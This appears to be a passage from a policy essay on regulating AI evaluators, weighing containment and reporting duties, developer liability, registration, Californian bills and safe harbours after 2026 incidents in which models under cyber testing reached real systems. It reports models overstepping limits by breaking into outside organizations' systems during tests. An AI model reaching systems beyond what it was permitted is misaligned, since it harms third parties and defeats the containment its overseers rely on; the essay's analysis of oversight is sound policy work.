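One option is to place duties on anyone who runs such tests. OpenAI (a developer), Irregular (a contractor) and AISI (a government body) would then all have had the same obligations. The duties would be fairly uncontroversial, because the testers have now recommended much of their content themselves. Anthropic wishes it had checked every route to the internet beforehand, watched the tests as they ran and told the model which systems were off limits. AISI is introducing live monitoring and will check that each task can be solved by permitted means. A law could also require testers to notify the authorities and any affected organization within a few days.

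Another option is to make developers responsible for their contractors. Anthropic has accepted something close to this, approaching its repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". OpenAI promised in August to review how it agrees on the scope of outside tests and when it allows internet access or reduced safeguards. Developers can enforce such terms because they decide who gets a model without its classifiers. The FRONTIER bill has a similar rule for the licensed organizations that would assess the largest developers. If one subcontracts part of an assessment, the subcontractor takes on the same obligations and the licensed organization remains fully responsible.

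But this gives a tester's customer more control over the test, which could weaken the test's independence. Each developer also sees only its own part of a contractor's work. Irregular knew that several of its customers had the same problem, and it timed its public account to follow theirs. A duty on developers alone would not change that arrangement. It would also not cover tests of open-weight models that no developer has commissioned.

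Governments could also require evaluators to register. Officials would then know which firms do this work and could warn them all. But registration wouldn't have covered OpenAI's internal tests, which led to the most serious incident. If it also covered developers' own testing teams, it would be much the same as a duty on everyone who runs these tests.

It is probably best to attach containment and reporting duties to the activity and require the developer to confirm that its contractor complies. If both had to report, the government would receive some duplicates, but that is a small drawback, and reporting by both would have avoided the six-day wait between AISI's discovery and OpenAI learning of it.

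### SB 813 and AB 1405

Two Californian bills deal with people who assess AI systems. The version of AB 1405 that the state Assembly passed in 2025 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out certain audits, and would let the public report misconduct by enrolled auditors to that agency. An early version of SB 813, also from 2025, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits over injuries or damage.

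Both bills focus mainly on assessors' independence and competence, so that others can trust their judgement. A firm could meet those standards and still leave a test environment connected to the internet. A cyber test commissioned by a developer before release also probably would not count as an audit under AB 1405. To cover the incidents of 2026, either bill would have needed rules on how assessors contain a model during testing.

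A federal duty to report hacking incidents might do more, and President Trump's new task force will reportedly consider one. If the rule applies only to laboratories, it will have the same gap as the FRONTIER bill, because a contractor or university that discovers an incident would have no duty to report it.

### Would evaluation duties deter testing?

The main objection to all these duties is that they could reduce independent testing, which Bommasani and colleagues want more of. Testing firms are small and work to tight deadlines. If the duties made outside testing slow or legally risky, developers might do more testing in-house, where nobody else sees the results, and testers might choose easier exercises. Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access, because real attackers use the internet and a closed simulation can underestimate what a model could do for them.

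Some of this burden has arisen without any new law. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Irregular has cut off all internet access for the models it tests until it can contain them better. Another serious breach could lead developers or governments to impose much broader restrictions.

Supporters of a duty can reply that the basic precautions take few resources compared with the tests. Matthew Mittelsteadt, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Semafor that keeping a model off the internet is a matter of "basic control measures". Matt Fredrikson, who runs the testing firm Gray Swan, was less sure that existing practices are enough. If he is right, a detailed statute would soon be out of date, and it would be safer to impose a general duty to contain the model, with technical standards that officials can revise.

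The design of the duty can also limit the deterrent. If it applies equally to in-house tests, a developer cannot avoid the duty by dropping its outside testers. Reports should also carry some legal protection, because a firm that admits its model broke into a company would otherwise be giving evidence to prosecutors and to that company's lawyers. There is a precedent in American aviation, where pilots who report an unintentional violation to a confidential programme within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless they committed a crime.

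There is no direct evidence yet on how much a duty would deter testing, but there is better evidence on what happens without one. Anthropic and AISI voluntarily published detailed accounts, while Google said nothing publicly until a newspaper found out. The two victims that Anthropic reached did not know that anyone had entered their systems. An organization in that position needs to change its passwords and check for further damage, whether or not the tester wants publicity.

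### Protection for testers

In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour for independent testers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Many developers' terms of service forbid the kind of probing that finds flaws, so researchers who do it without permission risk losing their accounts or being sued. Longpre and colleagues asked developers to promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow established practices for disclosing flaws, and not to suspend their accounts. They also suggested that trusted bodies such as universities could help decide who qualifies.

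The legal part of this safe harbour depends on conduct, so a student and a professor who behave in the same way get the same protection. The part on accounts gives some weight to affiliation, because a developer needs to know quickly whether a suspicious user is a researcher or a criminal. Bommasani and colleagues also support safe harbours for outside evaluators, as a way to learn more than developers choose to disclose.

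A developer's promise not to sue would have done little to protect the testers of 2026, because they already had the developers' permission and the people with a grievance were outsiders. OpenAI can promise not to sue AISI, but it can't give up claims that belong to GitHub, the software platform whose terms of service the agents broke. Only a law or the affected organization itself could remove those claims. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research designed to avoid harm. That policy is also based on conduct, but it doesn't prevent private lawsuits.

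The events of 2026 give little support to protection based on affiliation. A leading developer, a contractor trusted by its competitors and a government institute all let models reach real systems. Any of them would probably have qualified for a protection reserved for reputable organizations. Under a conduct test, protection would instead depend on whether the tester had checked the environment, set clear limits, monitored the run, stopped it promptly and told those affected. AISI would do well on its response and less well on monitoring, by its own account.

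Affiliation is more useful for deciding who gets access. A criminal could claim to be a safety tester, and a developer can't judge the conduct of someone who hasn't started yet. The developer can reasonably vet a person's employer and background before giving them a powerful model with its safeguards off. If an accident then happens, the person's legal protection should depend on how carefully they worked.

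### The four test actors

Suppose Evaluator C tests Company A's model with its safeguards off, and the model breaks into a real company without hurting anyone. Under SB 53, Evaluator C would have no duty, and Company A would have to report only if the model had deceived Company A in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. A misdirected attack normally wouldn't meet that condition.

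Under the FRONTIER bill, Company A would probably have to report a loss of control. But Evaluator C could delay that report by taking a week to tell its client, unless their contract set a deadline. Evaluator C could also report the incident directly, but only as a member of the public.

A duty on anyone who runs such tests would apply to Evaluator C before the accident. Evaluator C would have to check the environment, monitor the runs and report the breach itself. Forty people could manage this, especially since a serious tester should do most of it already. A duty placed only on developers would apply to Evaluator C through its contract with Company A, but wouldn't cover tests of an open-weight model for its own research. Registration would record Evaluator C's name without making the test any safer. A safe harbour based on conduct would protect Evaluator C if it had taken the precautions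 and told the victim promptly, regardless of its size or lack of a university connection.

Company A would have the same duties for its in-house cyber tests as Evaluator C. Consortium B would have them only if it ran such tests itself, for example to decide whether publishing its weights was safe. Researcher D would have none of these duties, because fine-tuning a model on virology data isn't a test of its ability to attack computers.
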